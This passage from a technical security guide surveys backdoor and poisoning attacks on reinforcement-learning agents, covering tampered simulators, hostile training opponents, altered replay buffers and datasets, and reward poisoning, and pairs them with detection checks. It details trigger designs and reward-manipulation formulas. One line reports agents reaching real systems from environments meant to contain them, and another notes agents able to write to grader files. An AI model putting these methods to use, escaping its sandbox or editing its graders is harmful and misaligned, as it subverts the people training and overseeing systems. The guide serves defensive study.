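Daze also works against other learning algorithms, though less consistently. Against TD3, an algorithm for continuous control, it reached an ASR of at least 99.5% on all three MuJoCo tasks. (The clean Hopper score in that comparison is identical to the PPO score, so it may be a copying error.) Against DQN, it reached 96.5% on Q*bert but only 74.1% on Breakout at the same 0.3% rate.

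In further Hopper experiments, showing the trigger more often did not reliably make the attack more successful, but keeping the agent dazed for longer did. The ASR was between 25% and 40% with the shortest dazed spells and between 86% and 98% with the longest. A simulator that uses Daze effectively is therefore likely to leave runs of wrongly executed moves in the training data, which could help detect the attack. These runs will be most common early in training, because an agent that has learned to obey the trigger no longer gets dazed.

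In the tests on physical robots, the trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam hanging from the ceiling. The researchers varied its position and size in simulation so that the policy would recognize it from different angles. They also made the real rooms nearly identical to the simulated ones, with flat walls to keep background objects out of view. A cluttered warehouse would be a harder test. In Waiter, the ball-carrying task, the backdoor reduced the average benign return by 11%.

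### A training partner that loses on purpose

Many policies learn by playing with or against other agents, which teams often download ready-made. In SCAB (Supply-Chain Backdoor), the downloaded agent is the attacker. Liu and colleagues let it see and do only what any player can, but it can lose on purpose at times it chooses.

The attacker prepares four things: a policy that plays to win, a policy that loses as fast as it can from any position, a detector that works out the victim's last move from changes on the screen, and a program that switches between the policies. During the victim's training, the attacker's agent mostly plays to win. Occasionally it makes the trigger moves, which in the main experiments means doing nothing for four steps. It then returns to normal play and watches the victim's moves. If the victim also does nothing for four steps, as the attacker wants, the agent starts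 losing on purpose. In Pong it avoids the ball, in Boxing it moves its head into the victim's fist, and in Surround it steers into the nearest wall. After giving away enough points, it goes back to playing to win.

During training, the victim learns that if it stands still after the opponent has stood still, the opponent gives away easy points. The game's own scoring awards these points. An opponent who knows the trigger can later stand still to make the victim do the same, without giving away the points.

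In the warehouse version, a second robot might share the aisles with the delivery robot. Its downloaded policy makes it pause for four steps, then clear the way if the delivery robot pauses too. After enough repetitions, the delivery robot learns to pause when another robot does, so anyone who can make another robot pause can stop the delivery robot.

The best results Liu and colleagues report, with 3% of the data corrupted, are a peak attack success rate (ASR) above 90% and a fall of more than 80% in the victim's return. ASR here is the share of triggers that produced the whole four-step response. The table covers the PPO experiments on three Atari games at the 3% setting. The CNN is a convolutional network that receives only the last ten frames, while the LSTM also retains information from earlier ones.

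| Game | Network | ASR | Return without triggers | Return with triggers in 30% of steps | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | CNN | 34.4% | 15.3 | 9.4 | 39% |
| Pong | LSTM | 48.0% | 14.1 | 3.7 | 74% |
| Boxing | CNN | 35.0% | 87.6 | 57.1 | 35% |
| Boxing | LSTM | 91.3% | 82.6 | 13.1 | 84% |
| Surround | CNN | 67.3% | 8.9 | 5.0 | 44% |
| Surround | LSTM | 83.2% | 9.0 | 0.7 | 92% |

The attack success rate (ASR) exceeded 90% only for Boxing with PPO and an LSTM. With DQN, it ranged from 31.4% to 86.5%. The victim's return fell by more than 80% in three of the twelve combinations of game, algorithm and network. All three used an LSTM and faced an opponent that spent 30% of its steps on trigger moves. When trigger moves took up 10% of steps, the Boxing victim's return fell by 18%. Memory matters because the victim has to connect a response with points that arrive later.

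SCAB's 3% is the probability that the agent starts a trigger, not a poisoning rate in the usual sense. The published pseudocode applies this probability at every step of normal play. Each trigger lasts four steps, so trigger moves should make up roughly a tenth of play outside the losing spells, and the deliberate losing comes on top of that. Comparing SCAB's 3% directly with Daze's 0.3% could therefore mislead.

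For comparison, Liu and colleagues ran an older attack, *BACKDOORL* (2021), in the same Boxing setting. Its trigger is also an opponent that stands still, but the attacker builds the victim's policy directly. *BACKDOORL* reached 93.6%, so SCAB performed almost as well without control of the victim's training.

Liu and colleagues also describe the attack as hard to notice, but their results make this claim less convincing. In Pong with a CNN, the return without triggers fell from 18.9 for a clean victim to 15.3 at the 3% setting. In Surround at 1%, training episodes averaged 1,837 steps, 48% longer than the 1,241 in clean training. In Simple Push, a game with continuous actions, the untriggered return at 3% was −42.7, compared with −24.4 for a clean victim. A team could have spotted any of these differences by comparing against a clean run, but not if it had only ever trained against the hostile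 agent.

The success rates are also uncertain. In Pong, the same pairing of a three-step trigger with a three-step response has a success rate of 67.3% in one set of results and 39.7% in another, with no explanation for the difference.

### Triggers that belong to the normal environment

A backdoor trigger can be an ordinary event, such as an opponent standing still for a moment. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (2021) named triggers of this type "in-distribution" and suggested that they would be harder to detect. *Backdoors in DRL* (Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues, 2025) defines them as triggers that occur naturally in the data the model sees during training, evaluation and deployment. A pallet beside a trolley could be one. The attacker only needs to arrange ordinary things in the right way, without altering the camera's signal or bringing in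 a strange object.

*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) gives two examples of backdoor triggers. One is a missing tile in the wall of the game Breakout. The other is in a grid world where an agent must find a gap in a line of lava. Three extra lava squares lie nearby, and when they line up with the main line to form a cross, the agent walks into the lava. In 1,000 episodes without this trigger, the backdoored agent and a clean one both succeeded about 95% of the time.

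A person looking through screenshots would probably miss both triggers. Vyas and colleagues tested an automatic method that learns what clean frames have in common and removes whatever doesn't fit. It removed a white square from the corner of the Breakout screen but left the missing tile unchanged. Their definition is looser than Ashcraft and colleagues', however. The missing tile looks plausible, but the game's rules make it practically impossible, so a check based on those rules could still catch it.

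Ashcraft and colleagues built four environments for studying backdoors and found that in-distribution triggers can take an attacker more effort to set up and be harder for a model to learn. They also wrote that changing the reward seemed mandatory. Daze has since shown otherwise, but its theorems don't cover triggers that occur in the normal task. If the pallet and trolley sometimes stand together in unpoisoned training steps, driving forward there leads to a real crash, which works against the backdoor.

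LavaWorld, the simplest of the four environments, has an out-of-distribution trigger, but it is relevant to assessing wrappers. The attack intercepts each observation and multiplies its numbers or adds to them, much as a wrapper does when it scales inputs. With two poisoned copies of the environment for every eight clean ones, the agents reached the goal in 98% to 99% of ordinary episodes and entered the lava in 98% of triggered ones. These percentages overstate the attack's reliability, because training could stop once a model passed thresholds of 98% and 95%, and the results include only models that learned the intended behaviour. They still show that code in a wrapper's position is enough to implant a backdoor. The published version of Daze is also a wrapper, around an otherwise benign simulator.

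### Checking what the simulator did

Rathbun and colleagues know of no defence that applies directly to Daze. Several general defences need clean data as a baseline, which a team with only a malicious simulator doesn't have. For now, they advise using simulators whose code the team can read. A reviewer should look for code that replaces an action or returns a state without advancing the physics. Legitimate simulators may also contain such code for domain randomization, which varies a simulator's appearance, sensor noise and sometimes actions so that the policy will work in the real world. A reviewer who finds such code should ask what it is for, and switch it off and check whether it stays off.

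The most direct check on Daze is to compare the actions the policy requested with those the simulator executed. The simulator's own log of executed actions is of little use here, so the team should record the robot's position and heading before and after each step, work out which action would produce that change, and compare it with the request. In SCAB, the attacker's detector works out the executed action from screen images alone and was right more than 99.5% of the time in every game tested, which is some evidence that the check can work. The record should begin with the first training step, when dazed spells are most frequent.

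Runs of consecutive mismatches are stronger evidence of tampering than single mismatches. Suppose legitimate randomization makes the movement differ from the request in 5% of steps, independently of one another. Six mismatches in a row then have a probability of 0.05⁶, so two million steps would contain about 0.03 such runs on average. If a dazed robot chooses randomly among four actions, each action has a 75% chance of differing from the request, and the probability of six mismatches in a row is 0.75⁶, or 18%. The independence assumption may not hold, because a simulator that imitates a sticking wheel also produces long runs. The team should therefore check what came just before each run and whether the same view keeps appearing.

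This comparison would miss a simulator that executes actions faithfully but falsifies observations, as well as SCAB, where the simulator executes every move as requested. Rathbun and colleagues suggest looking for correlations between triggered states, dazed states and the target action. They expect false alarms to be the main difficulty, but they don't test the idea.

A second simulator can supply the missing baseline. The same random seed won't produce the same episode in a different program, so the team has to save each state and action from the training run, load the state into the second simulator, apply the action and compare the next states. It should do this one step at a time, because small differences in friction or collisions add up over a whole episode. Repeating the episode in the original simulator with the same seed isn't enough, because any falsified steps may repeat too.

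A small sample is enough if the simulator misbehaves at a steady rate. With triggers in 0.3% of steps, as in the Atari experiments, 1,000 randomly chosen steps have a 95% chance of including at least one. The sample must come from the actual training run, because a short demonstration may not set off the same behaviour. Replay would miss any problem in code the two simulators share, such as a common wrapper, and any change smaller than the normal difference between them. It also requires access to the simulator's full internal state, which a camera image doesn't provide. Neither the Daze paper nor the SCAB paper reports trying replay.

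Logging rare states takes less work. In the Intersection task, the trigger in Daze is a plus sign that appears in 1% of the two million steps, or 20,000 views. A random sample of 500 views would contain about five with the trigger. A program can also group similar observations and show a person a few examples from each small group, along with the actions and returns that followed.

Someone still has to recognize a trigger as odd, and real sensors make that harder. On the physical robots in the Daze experiments, bright objects made parts of the depth image read zero, so a simulator's frames can include strange patches for a good reason. In-distribution triggers are even harder to recognize because each object in the picture is normal. For those, the log should also count combinations, such as which objects stand next to each other, but there may be far too many to review. Of these results,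 the failure on the missing Breakout tile comes closest to testing this check, and it suggests that looking for unusual pixels is not enough.

### Changing the opponents

The most direct way to protect against SCAB is to train without third-party agents. Liu and colleagues produced their normal opponent by letting ten randomly initialized policies compete and keeping the best. A team with enough computing time could make its own opponents the same way. These opponents could still be weak or too similar to one another, but they would not include the attacker's agent.

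A team that needs outside agents can at least accept only network weights and refuse agents that come with their own program. This would block the published version of SCAB, though perhaps not a later one. SCAB's agent has to track its own score and switch between behaviours, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge takes slightly more than an ordinary network.

Mixing in other opponents is less certain to work. In Pong with a CNN, reducing the trigger setting from 3% to 1% lowered the ASR only from 34.4% to 33.4%, which suggests that a hostile agent could remain effective with a smaller share of training. Liu and colleagues say that victims trained against diverse opponents stay vulnerable, but they report little detail. Their clearest evidence comes from a four-player version of Pong, where the ASR was 42.1% with one hostile agent on the opposing team and normal players in the other places.

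Replacing a hostile opponent after the victim has trained against it helps only a little. In Surround, 128,000 further steps against normal players lowered the attack success rate from 83.2% to 69.5%. The victim still lost 67% of its return when triggers filled 30% of the opponent's steps. A team that discovers a hostile opponent should therefore retrain from a version of the policy that was never trained against it.

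Testers can also check a policy by having a new opponent stand still or repeat one move for several steps and seeing whether the policy behaves strangely. Repetitive patterns are a sensible place to start, because the victims in SCAB learned them most easily. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) automates this by searching for the sequence of opponent moves that reduces the policy's performance most. Such probes would miss triggers outside the patterns they try, and a bad result may only mean that the policy is weak. How the policy copes with hostile opponents after deployment is a separate test.

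If agents write and run code in an environment, the assessor must also check what they can reach from inside it. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that agents had reached real systems from training or test environments meant to contain them. A team should treat the boundary around such an environment as a separate component, with its own row in the inventory and its own test.

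## Checking experience buffers and recorded datasets

An attacker can train the delivery robot on events that never happened by editing a few records before the robot learns from them, even if the simulator hasn't been tampered with. The learning algorithm uses only the stored states, actions and rewards, and nothing in a record proves that the event took place.

### How TrojDRL alters the records

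In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) planted what they believed were the first backdoors in deep reinforcement learning. They put a small patch in the corner of some frames from Atari games and changed the rewards for those frames to favour a target action.

TrojDRL considers two attackers. The first is a company that trains agents for others and can change everything, including the frames, the rewards and the agent's actions. It forces the target action in half of the triggered steps, with a reward of +1, and some other action in the rest, with a reward of −1. The second attacker has only tampered with the environment, so it can change the frames and rewards but has to wait for the agent to choose the target action. The attacks needed as few as 20,000 triggered states out of 80 million (0.025%).

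To measure the damage in Breakout, Kiourti and colleagues kept the patch on the screen until the agent lost a life. The attacked agent lasted 24 steps on average with the stronger attacker and 26 with the weaker one. A clean agent that saw the same patch lasted 723 steps, so the patch was harmless by itself. The stronger attacker's control over the agent's actions made little difference in this game.

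### When a fixed bonus is too small

Suppose again that the coloured square appears when a shelf stands directly in front of the robot. Turning left has an expected return of 5, made up of −1 for the step and 6 for what follows, after discounting. Driving forward costs 50 and ends the episode. TrojDRL replaces only the reward for the triggered step:

| Stored reward | Return for forward | Return for left |
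|---|---|---|
| Honest | −50 | −1 + 6 = 5 |
| Fixed at +1 or −1 | 1 | −1 + 6 = 5 |
| Fixed at +4 or −4 | 4 | −4 + 6 = 2 |
| SleeperNets | 1 | −6 + 6 = 0 |

Rewards of +1 and −1 remove the penalty for the crash, but the robot still learns to turn left because a crash also prevents the later delivery. Rewards of +4 and −4 are enough to change this here, but not two steps from the delivery point, where the correct move leads to a delivery worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, for a total of −4 + 9 = 5.

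A very large bonus can spoil the ordinary behaviour instead. The robot can collect it at every square, so a long route may earn more reward than a short one. The SleeperNets paper uses two small examples to prove that a fixed bonus can fail in either way, however large it is. The second problem may explain one of the paper's Car Racing results, in which agents with a TrojDRL backdoor kept only 26.6% of a clean agent's return.

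SleeperNets waits until an episode is over, when the attacker can calculate what followed each step. It then sets the triggered step's reward to

$$r_t = \mathbf{1}[a_t = a^{\dagger}] - \gamma \hat{V}(s_{t+1})$$

where $a^{\dagger}$ is the target action and $\hat{V}(s_{t+1})$ is the return that followed. Subtracting the future return cancels it, so the target action is worth 1 and everything else 0, whatever happens next. The attack also adjusts the reward one step earlier, in this case from −1 to 3.5, so that arriving at a square neither helps nor hurts the robot. SleeperNets reached an ASR of 100% in all six tasks tested. TrojDRL, without control over actions, ranged from 57.2% to 99.8%.

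These adjustments leave traces because the robot's reward function can only produce +10, −50 and −1. A stored reward of −6 or 3.5 therefore proves that something changed the number. A check that only tested whether each reward lay between −50 and +10 would miss both.

### Changing the recorded action

Many training programs clip rewards to a narrow range, which would undo much of what SleeperNets does. In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) study what an attacker can achieve while keeping rewards within the task's normal range. In their example, one action leads to +1 on every later step, and the target action ends the episode with no reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first action has a value of 9. If no reward may exceed 1, the attacker can raise the target action's value to at most 1. Forcing the agent to take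 the target action more often doesn't help, because the action's value stays the same.

The Q-Incept attack changes the recorded action after the episode has ended. When the robot turned left and did well, the altered record shows that it saw a coloured square and drove forward. Everything recorded after that step stays the same, so the robot learns that driving forward when it sees a square leads to a delivery. In the example above, the target action is now worth 1 + 9 = 10, which is more than 9.

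Q-Incept chooses its records by training its own Q-network on the agent's experience and favouring steps that went much better or much worse than expected. It relabels the better steps with the target action and gives them the highest reward seen so far, while the worse steps keep their actions and get the lowest reward. The table shows the average ASR over five training runs when all three attacks were limited to the range of observed rewards.

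| Task | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| CAGE-2 (defending a computer network) | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |

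The two weaker results for Q-Incept also varied a lot between runs, and in CAGE-2 the ASR fell to 30.6% when the poisoning rate was halved. Without the relabelling, the ASR in CAGE-2 stayed below 5%. The attack therefore depends most on the relabelling, which a defender can check for if they can establish which actions the agent actually took.

Rathbun and colleagues suggest that Highway Merge resisted attack partly because all its rewards are positive, so the attacker cannot punish the agent for choosing other actions. The delivery robot, by contrast, has a penalty of −50, which its makers chose for safety. An attacker can therefore store −50 for any action other than "forward" without leaving the normal range. Even TrojDRL would then succeed in front of the shelf, because driving forward would be worth 10 and turning left would be worth −50 + 6 = −44.

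### A rollout buffer that does the tampering

SleeperNets and Q-Incept require an intruder on the training machine. Vyas and colleagues (AAAI conference proceedings, March 2026) instead put the tampering in the buffer's code. In their attack, TrojanentRL, the victim installs a rollout buffer that works normally until it detects a white pixel in the corner of an image. The buffer then alters the record so that the target action looks rewarding. They trained for 80 million steps per game, with poisoning rates between 0.020% and 0.025%.

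| Game | Clean data accuracy | Attack effectiveness rate | ASR | ASR of TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 100% | 97.2% | 98.85% |
| Breakout | 97.8% | 40.8% | 29.86% | 26.9% |
| Q*bert | 89.52% | 70.88% | 31.3% | 32.87% |
| Space Invaders | 98% | 77.89% | 23.46% | 26.8% |
| Seaquest | 75.83% | 98.67% | 96.74% | 99.47% |
| Beam Rider | 91.27% | 92.2% | 100% | 100% |

The attack success rate was above 96% in three games and below 32% in the other three. TrojanentRL had a higher rate than TrojDRL only in Breakout, and did roughly as well in the other games. In Seaquest, the agent lost about a quarter of its ordinary performance, which a buyer with a clean agent for comparison would probably notice.

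TrojDRL's ASR depends heavily on the setup. In Breakout, it is 26.9% here but 99.8% in the SleeperNets experiments, so a low ASR in one study is not a good reason to rule out an attack on a different pipeline.

Vyas and colleagues didn't measure TrojanentRL's resistance to retraining, which depends on the defender keeping the malicious buffer. They tested two retraining defences, BIRD and SHINE, but only against InfrectroRL, their attack on the weights of a trained model. Defenders will often keep the buffer by accident, because teams usually retrain by rerunning their old script, which installs the same packages. Vyas and colleagues also assume that people rarely inspect or change a buffer, but one of the two works they cite for this introduces a sequence model, Mamba, and doesn't study how engineers work.

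A team that switches to an independent buffer should also retrain from fresh weights, because the old weights may still contain the backdoor even after the hostile code is gone. Changing the architecture makes no difference if the team keeps the old buffer.

### Why plant a backdoor if you control the library?

A backdoor doesn't help an attacker steal passwords or use the victim's processors, and hostile library code can do both without one. Backdoors are also unreliable, with a success rate of around 30% in half of the Atari games, and they require the attacker to know something about the task. An attacker who writes a general-purpose buffer can't know whether action 2 means "forward" or "stop" on a stranger's robot, or where a coloured square would appear in the camera image.

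However, a backdoor lets the attacker affect a system they can't otherwise access, as it does for a contractor whose access ends at the handover. If the robot has no internet connection and the makers allow only the network's weights and a few drivers on it, the weights may be the attacker's only way in. The backdoor also remains after the makers remove the library, unless they discard the policy too.

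Tampering with records also helps an attacker because it looks like ordinary work. Malware that steals passwords has to open files and contact another computer, and a team can block both by running the library with few permissions. But the buffer normally writes rewards into memory, so no permission system will block malware from writing false ones there. A sandbox is still the best protection against password theft, which is the more likely attack, but it does not prevent this tampering on its own.

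TrojanentRL makes most sense for an attacker who targets a particular victim and knows its robots but can't run code on them.

### Recorded datasets

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset of past states, actions and rewards, and never tries anything itself. The delivery robot's makers might buy a million recorded steps from other warehouses. The seller, or anybody who handled the file on the way, could alter them. (People's recorded preferences can be poisoned too, a problem for reward models.)

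Offline algorithms tend to avoid actions that are rare in the data, because they can't test them. This also blocks crude poisoning. In the comparison below, BAFFLE, an attack by Gong and colleagues (2024), alters a random 10% of records. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, alter half as many and choose them carefully.

CS-GBA poisons the records with the largest temporal-difference error because they change the learner's estimates most. This error is the gap between an estimate of the return and a revised estimate that uses the recorded reward and the next state. The trigger sets one sensor value to its 95th percentile, which is high but normal, and leaves related values unchanged. For example, the delivery robot's data might show a high speed while its wheels turn slowly. The attack also stores a high reward and a poor action that still resembles the recorded behaviour.

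The table gives average rewards for CQL, the most cautious of the three algorithms tested, on simulated walking and running tasks.

| Task | Attack and poisoning rate | No trigger | Trigger every 10 steps | Every 20 steps | Every 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | BAFFLE, 10% | 3,402 | 1,336 | 3,234 | 3,345 |
| Walker2d | CS-GBA, 5% | 3,430 | 452 | 3,166 | 3,176 |
| HalfCheetah | BAFFLE, 10% | 4,695 | 2,944 | 3,814 | 4,338 |
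| HalfCheetah | CS-GBA, 5% | 4,726 | 2,873 | 3,669 | 4,266 |
| Hopper | BAFFLE, 10% | 951 | 29 | 286 | 1,020 |
| Hopper | CS-GBA, 5% | 1,941 | 33 | 1,377 | 1,930 |

CS-GBA greatly reduces the reward when the trigger appears every ten steps. When it appears every 50 steps, the reward in Hopper falls by less than 1%. BAFFLE looks stronger in Hopper, but it halves the reward even without a trigger, so an ordinary test would reveal the problem. Raising CS-GBA's poisoning rate to 10% had the same effect, cutting the untriggered reward to 937.

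Zhao and colleagues report rewards but not how often the agent took the attacker's action. They also don't show how an unpoisoned agent copes with a false sensor reading every ten steps, which might make any walking robot stumble. Their comparison with randomly chosen records partly fills this gap. In Walker2d, random selection with the same trigger still left a reward of 2,972, so the false reading alone can't explain the fall to 452. In Hopper, random selection reduced the reward from 1,989 to 1,031, and the false reading itself may have caused part of that loss.

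Attacks on recorded datasets also use much higher poisoning rates than online attacks, which should make the poisoning easier to spot. At a rate of 5%, a million records would include 50,000 poisoned ones, compared with 3,000 at Q-Incept's usual rate of 0.3%.

### Agents that learn under a safety limit

Some training methods count safety violations separately from rewards. The agent earns reward for reaching its goal, incurs a "cost" for entering dangerous areas, and has to keep the average cost below a limit. *PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a backdoor that makes such an agent ignore the limit.

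The attacker runs the whole training process and starts with two policies, a safe one and a reckless one that only maximizes reward. At each step, the buffer stores an action from each. Training pulls the new policy towards the safe action and away from the reckless one in ordinary states, but does the reverse when the trigger is present. The trigger is a cross-shaped arrangement of five vases, which somebody could set up without touching the robot's software.

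In one test, when the vases formed the cross, the cost rose from 22.9 to 55.2, well above the limit of 25. The reward also rose, from 21.0 to 24.3, and a team that watched only the reward would have mistaken this for an improvement. Clean agents of the same type behaved much the same with and without the cross, so the arrangement alone did not cause the change.

Guo and colleagues tested 45 combinations of task, safe-training method and trigger frequency, and 40 met their criteria for both effectiveness and stealth. The criteria are lenient because they compare averages, and one combination passed with an average triggered cost of 25.25 and a standard deviation of 30.62. Four of the five failures occurred when triggered episodes were rarest, about one in 25.

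Guo and colleagues describe the attack as non-poisoning. The stored rewards and costs are genuine, but the policy learns from the reckless actions in the buffer. An outside buyer can't check the buffer reliably, because the attacker owns the training records and could hand over a clean set. The buyer has to test the policy instead, and measure cost separately from reward.

### Prioritized replay

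Prioritized replay draws old records with large temporal-difference errors more often than random sampling would, on the theory that the agent has most to learn from surprises. A false reward can cause a large error, so this method may multiply the effect of a few poisoned records.

Suppose a buffer holds 1,000 records, one of them poisoned, and draws records in proportion to their errors. If the poisoned record has an error of 5.5 and the others each have an error of 0.5, the poisoned record accounts for 5.5/505, or about 1.1% of draws, which is about eleven times its share of the buffer. The usual algorithm offsets some of this by giving such records less weight in each update, and the poisoned record's error shrinks once the agent has learned from it.

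CS-GBA uses the same signal to choose its targets. In Hopper, with triggers every ten steps, poisoning the records with the largest errors resulted in a reward of 33, compared with 1,031 for poisoning random records. That experiment used fixed datasets, and the attacks on live training described above targeted PPO and similar algorithms, which don't use prioritized replay, so the size of the effect in live training is unknown. A team that uses prioritized replay can list the most frequently drawn records and inspect them. If the reasoning above is right, poisoned records should be near the top of that list early in training.

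### Which checks should catch which attacks

Only the reward-range entries for TrojDRL, SleeperNets and Q-Incept in this table are based on published examples. The other entries are inferences from how each attack works.

| Attack | Comparison with an independent log | Reward-range check | Recalculating rewards | Review of buffer code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | Yes | Yes, if its rewards are outside the range | Yes | No |
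| SleeperNets | Yes | Yes, if its rewards are outside the range | Yes | No |
| Q-Incept | Yes | No | Usually | No |
| TrojanentRL | Yes | Depends on the task | Usually | Yes |
| CS-GBA | Only if the collector kept a log | No | Usually | No |
| PNAct | No | No | No | No |

The independent log can detect more kinds of attack than the other checks. One program records each state, action and reward as it leaves the environment and reward function, and a second program compares these entries with what the learning algorithm receives. Q-Incept's false actions never took place in the environment, so they can't match an untampered log. The comparison should happen immediately before each update, because Han and colleagues' attack flips rewards after they have left the buffer. This check would miss Daze, because its false observations come from the simulator and would enter the log as genuine.

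The log has to be on a machine that the training program can't write to. Otherwise, the attacker SleeperNets assumes could alter both copies. The log needs little storage, since a 32-byte hash for each of 80 million observations takes about 2.6 gigabytes. Legitimate changes such as scaling or rounding also change the hash, so the log should record observations after the last wrapper has processed them. The wrappers then need a separate check.

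Comparing every record is worthwhile because a random sample must be large to reliably include rare poisoned records. At TrojanentRL's poisoning rate of 0.025%, a sample needs about 12,000 records for a 95% chance of including a poisoned one. At 0.0006%, the lowest rate reported for SleeperNets, it needs about 500,000.

PPO allows an easier check that needs no log. Its buffer usually stores the probability that the policy gave to each action. Before the first update from a new batch, recalculating this probability from the stored state and action should give the same number. If somebody has since added a trigger to the state or changed the action, the two numbers will usually differ. Programmers already use this comparison to find bugs, but it is untested against attackers, and it fails if the tampering code also updates the stored probability.

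### Looking for odd rewards and repeated values

Rathbun and colleagues propose flagging every reward outside the task's normal range. In their examples, this catches TrojDRL and SleeperNets without false alarms. In Q*bert, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, the two attacks produced values from −5 to +6. The check is less useful in Pong, where +1 and −1 are both ordinary scores, and Q-Incept is designed to stay within the normal range. A wrapper that clips rewards before storage can't correct values that are changed afterwards.

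Recalculating rewards is a stricter test than checking their range. The delivery robot's makers have the reward function, so they can apply it to each stored state and action and compare the result with the stored reward. This would expose a +10 recorded with no delivery point nearby, even though +10 is within the range. The test doesn't work for commercial datasets whose reward function is secret, or for rewards that depend on something missing from the records.

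Small groups of similar records with unusually high rewards also deserve a look, especially if they all contain the same action. Finding them automatically appears difficult. Kiourti and colleagues tried to separate poisoned records by clustering the network's activations, a method that had worked for image classifiers. The poisoned records were too few to form their own cluster, and even at a poisoning rate of 10% they ended up in a cluster of clean records. Agents also choose the same action for several legitimate reasons, so finding two distinct clusters for one action is not suspicious by itself.

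Counting repeated values may work better on datasets. The published version of CS-GBA writes the same sensor value and the same reward into every poisoned record. Real sensors rarely repeat a reading to the last decimal place, so 50,000 identical values would stand out. The attack also changes a record's state without changing the record before it. If a dataset stores both the state and the next state, a team can check that each record's state matches the next state in the previous record. Zhao and colleagues don't test either check.

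### Reviewing the buffer's code and tracing the data

A hash shows whether the installed buffer is the same file that the team reviewed, but not whether that file is safe, because a malicious official release also has a valid hash. Somebody has to read the code, and a rollout buffer is usually short enough for that. It should store records, calculate a few quantities from them and return them. TrojanentRL's buffer checks pixels in the corner of an image, which a legitimate buffer has no need to do. A reviewer should question any line that makes a decision based on the contents of an observation, or changes an action or reward after storing it.

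The team can also feed the same recorded experience into its own buffer and an independent one, then compare their outputs. As with a simulator, the recording has to come from the real training run.

For a dataset, the equivalent is a record of who collected it, with what equipment, and who has changed it since. Vyas and colleagues call for this kind of tracking for models at the end of their paper, but don't test it. A hash from the original publisher, obtained separately from the file, would reveal changes made in transit, but it wouldn't protect against tampering by the publisher.

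Many datasets combine data from several sources, so each record should carry a label naming its source. If a source later proves untrustworthy, developers can remove its records and retrain on the rest. They can also train a second policy without the data from a suspect source, then compare the two policies on that source's observations. If the policies' actions differ sharply on a small set of similar states, those states are a good place to look for a trigger.

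## Checking reward functions, reward models and automatic graders

A stored reward can match an independent log and still be wrong, because whatever produced it may be faulty. The delivery robot's rewards come from a written function. Some goals, such as driving in a way that warehouse staff find comfortable, are hard to write as code. For those, the makers could show people pairs of recorded drives, ask which is better, and use the answers to train a *reward model*, a network that learns to score drives from these preferences. A third source of reward is an automatic grader, a program that checks finished work, such as a test suite that runs code written by a language model.

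| Source of reward | Who can change it | What tampering might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Written function | Engineers with access to the code; authors of wrappers and libraries that handle rewards | An altered number or condition |
| Reward model | The people who state preferences; whoever collects or publishes the pairs; whoever trains or publishes the model | Ordinary-looking pairs, or weights that nobody can read |
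| Automatic grader | Authors of the tests and reference answers; sometimes the agent, if it can write to the grader's files | A missing test or a loose tolerance |

### The smallest change that makes another policy best

A reward function that openly rewarded crashes would be easy to spot, so theorists study a more careful attacker, who looks for the smallest change that makes the attacker's chosen policy optimal. In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) worked out how large that change must be.

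Suppose the robot repeats the same trip and its only choice is between two aisles. The left aisle earns 5 per trip and the right aisle earns 3. The attacker wants the robot to use the right aisle, and needs that aisle to earn 0.1 more than the left to avoid a tie, so the rewards must change by a total of 2.1. The attacker could lower the left reward to 2.9, or move both rewards by 1.05, to 3.95 and 4.05. The total change is the same, but under the Euclidean measure used in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the even split is the smallest attack that works.

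For tasks with many states, Rakhsha and colleagues prove that such a change always exists, and that its cost lies between two bounds:

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\chi\rVert_\infty \;\le\; \lVert \hat{R}-R\rVert_p \;\le\; \lVert\chi\rVert_p$$

Here $R$ is the original reward function and $\hat{R}$ is the poisoned one that changes it least. The quantity $\chi(s,a)$ is how much better action $a$ is than the attacker's preferred action in state $s$, plus a margin, or zero if the preferred action is already better by at least that margin. A subscript of 1 means adding up the sizes of the changes, and ∞ means taking the largest. The number $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and is higher when the robot's next state depends less on its current state and action. The aisle example has only one state, so $\alpha$ is 1 and the bounds are 1.05 and 2.1. The two attacks above meet them exactly, one for the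 largest change and the other for the total.

The proof assumes that the attacker knows the task completely and can change any reward by any amount, and that every state keeps recurring under any policy. Under these assumptions, the size of the change needed depends on how much worse the attacker's policy is than the best one, so a written reward function is easiest to subvert where two behaviours have nearly equal returns. If turning left has a return of 5 and driving forward into a shelf has a return of −50, an attacker would have to add more than 55 to the reward for driving forward to make it the best move. A reviewer would probably notice that change, but making the robot take a longer route requires a much smaller one.

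An attacker who alters rewards while the agent learns can succeed with even less total change to the rewards. In the aisle example, this attacker subtracts 2.1 whenever the robot goes left and leaves the right aisle alone. Once the robot has learned to go right, the attacker has almost nothing left to change. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition under which this works in linear problems, where the reward is a weighted sum of features of the state and action. The attacker has to find new weights that make the target action best by a positive margin without changing that action's reward. If no such weights exist, the total change needed for an attack grows in proportion to the length of training. This would happen if the only feature were "in an aisle", because any new weight would change both aisles' rewards equally. The guarantee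 covers the linear description of a task and may not hold for the real task.

As well as comparing the code of a written reward function with a trusted copy, the team should list the harmful behaviours that score almost as well as the best behaviour, and check after every edit that the ranking hasn't changed. Reviewers who look only for large edits would miss one that changes a value from 5 to 3.95.

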